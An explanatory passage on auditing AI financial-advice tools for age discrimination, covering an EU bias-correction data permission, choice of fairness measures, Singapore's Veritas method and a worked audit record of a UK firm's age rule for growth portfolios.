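The amendment also makes some audits easier. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends an existing permission to use sensitive personal data, such as health or ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. The permission previously covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, but now covers providers and users of all AI systems. The use must be strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. Auditors don't need this permission to use age, but it could help a firm check whether its advice tool serves customers with dementia badly.

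### Choosing a measure and a threshold

Chhun and colleagues give the most specific guidance on age. They say it is directly related to how long a client has to repay a loan or invest, how stable their income is, and how well they can absorb losses over time. These factors "generally justify differences in treatment based on age". However, these factors would not justify a tool that counts a client's time horizon twice.

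They conclude that EU and French law appears not to require unconditional parity in finance. They draw on *Test-Achats*, which stopped insurers from using sex as an input but didn't require men and women to pay the same on average.

One view is that when groups differ substantially, the auditor should usually choose between error-rate parity and predictive parity. Predictive parity fits better when the differences reflect a risk that the firm may properly consider, while error-rate parity may be better when they mainly reflect past discrimination.

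No threshold works for every measure and every decision. Chhun and colleagues recommend considering the size of the gap, how certain it is and what it means in practice, then checking whether the conclusion changes under different assumptions. They also recommend that each audit report three things about uncertainty:

- a confidence interval for every measure, and how the auditor calculated it
- how much the result varies when the firm retrains its own model
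- where the audit finds no significant gap, the smallest gap it could have detected.

Singapore's Veritas method is similar but puts more emphasis on justifying inputs. It builds on principles the country's central bank published in 2018, under which firms should justify systematically disadvantaging any group or using personal attributes such as age. A firm using Veritas describes the system's purpose, looks for bias in the data and model, measures any disadvantage, justifies the personal attributes it uses and plans how to monitor the results. Its software can help show how accuracy and fairness change when the firm removes an attribute.

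That comparison is useful when age might add little to information the firm already has, but less useful when age is a proxy for information the firm never asked for. Removing age might then make the model less accurate, which would look like a reason to keep it, although asking for the information would be better than either keeping or removing age. The European necessity test addresses this more directly because it requires the firm to consider other ways of achieving its aim. Veritas is also voluntary, so a completed assessment doesn't establish that a difference is lawful.

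### An audit record

Suppose a British firm uses the overcautious tool, which offers growth portfolios to 66% of younger clients and 25% of older ones. An auditor traces its extra caution to one rule, which bars the tool from offering a growth portfolio to clients aged 75 or over with a long horizon. The firm worries that these clients will need money for care sooner than they expect. The rule denies the offer to 60 clients who would otherwise have received it.

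The 41-point gap needs two entries in the audit, because the firm justifies each part differently. Both entries use the younger clients' rates as the standard.

| | 35 points from time horizon | 6 points from the age rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule the firm relies on | The FCA's suitability rules | The Equality Act's exception for financial services or, failing that, its general defence for age |
| Does it require or permit the difference? | Requires it where horizon affects what suits the client | Permits it if the firm meets the conditions |
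| How the firm measured the factor | It asked every client when they would need the money; when it asked 100 of them again, 96 gave the same answer | It used age in place of care needs, which it never asked about |
| 95% confidence interval | 31 to 39 points | 2 to 10 points |
| Alternatives tried | Ignoring horizon, which would give growth portfolios to about 320 older clients who need their money soon, up from 70 | Asking clients aged 75 or over whether other savings would cover care, which would restore 45 of the 60 offers |
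| Decision | Keep the difference | Replace the age rule with the question |
| Who approved it | Head of advice | Head of advice and head of compliance |

The auditor should also record what the audit could have missed. Among clients with a short horizon, the tool makes the offer to 10% of each age group. But the sample includes only 200 younger clients with a short horizon, so the audit could easily have missed a true gap of less than about 7 percentage points.

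The firm can't rely on the exception for financial services, because it has no information about how often its clients need to pay for care. Its aim is legitimate, since a client who has to sell shares after a crash to pay for a care home could suffer serious harm. But the age rule isn't necessary, because a single question would identify the clients at risk without excluding the others. Asking only older clients would still treat clients differently by age, but the difference would be much milder and the firm could probably justify it.

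With the new question, the tool would offer growth portfolios to 225 of the 300 older clients with a long horizon, or 75%, compared with 80% of the younger ones. The remaining 15 clients affected by the old rule have no other savings to pay for care, so the suitability rules support giving them more cautious advice.
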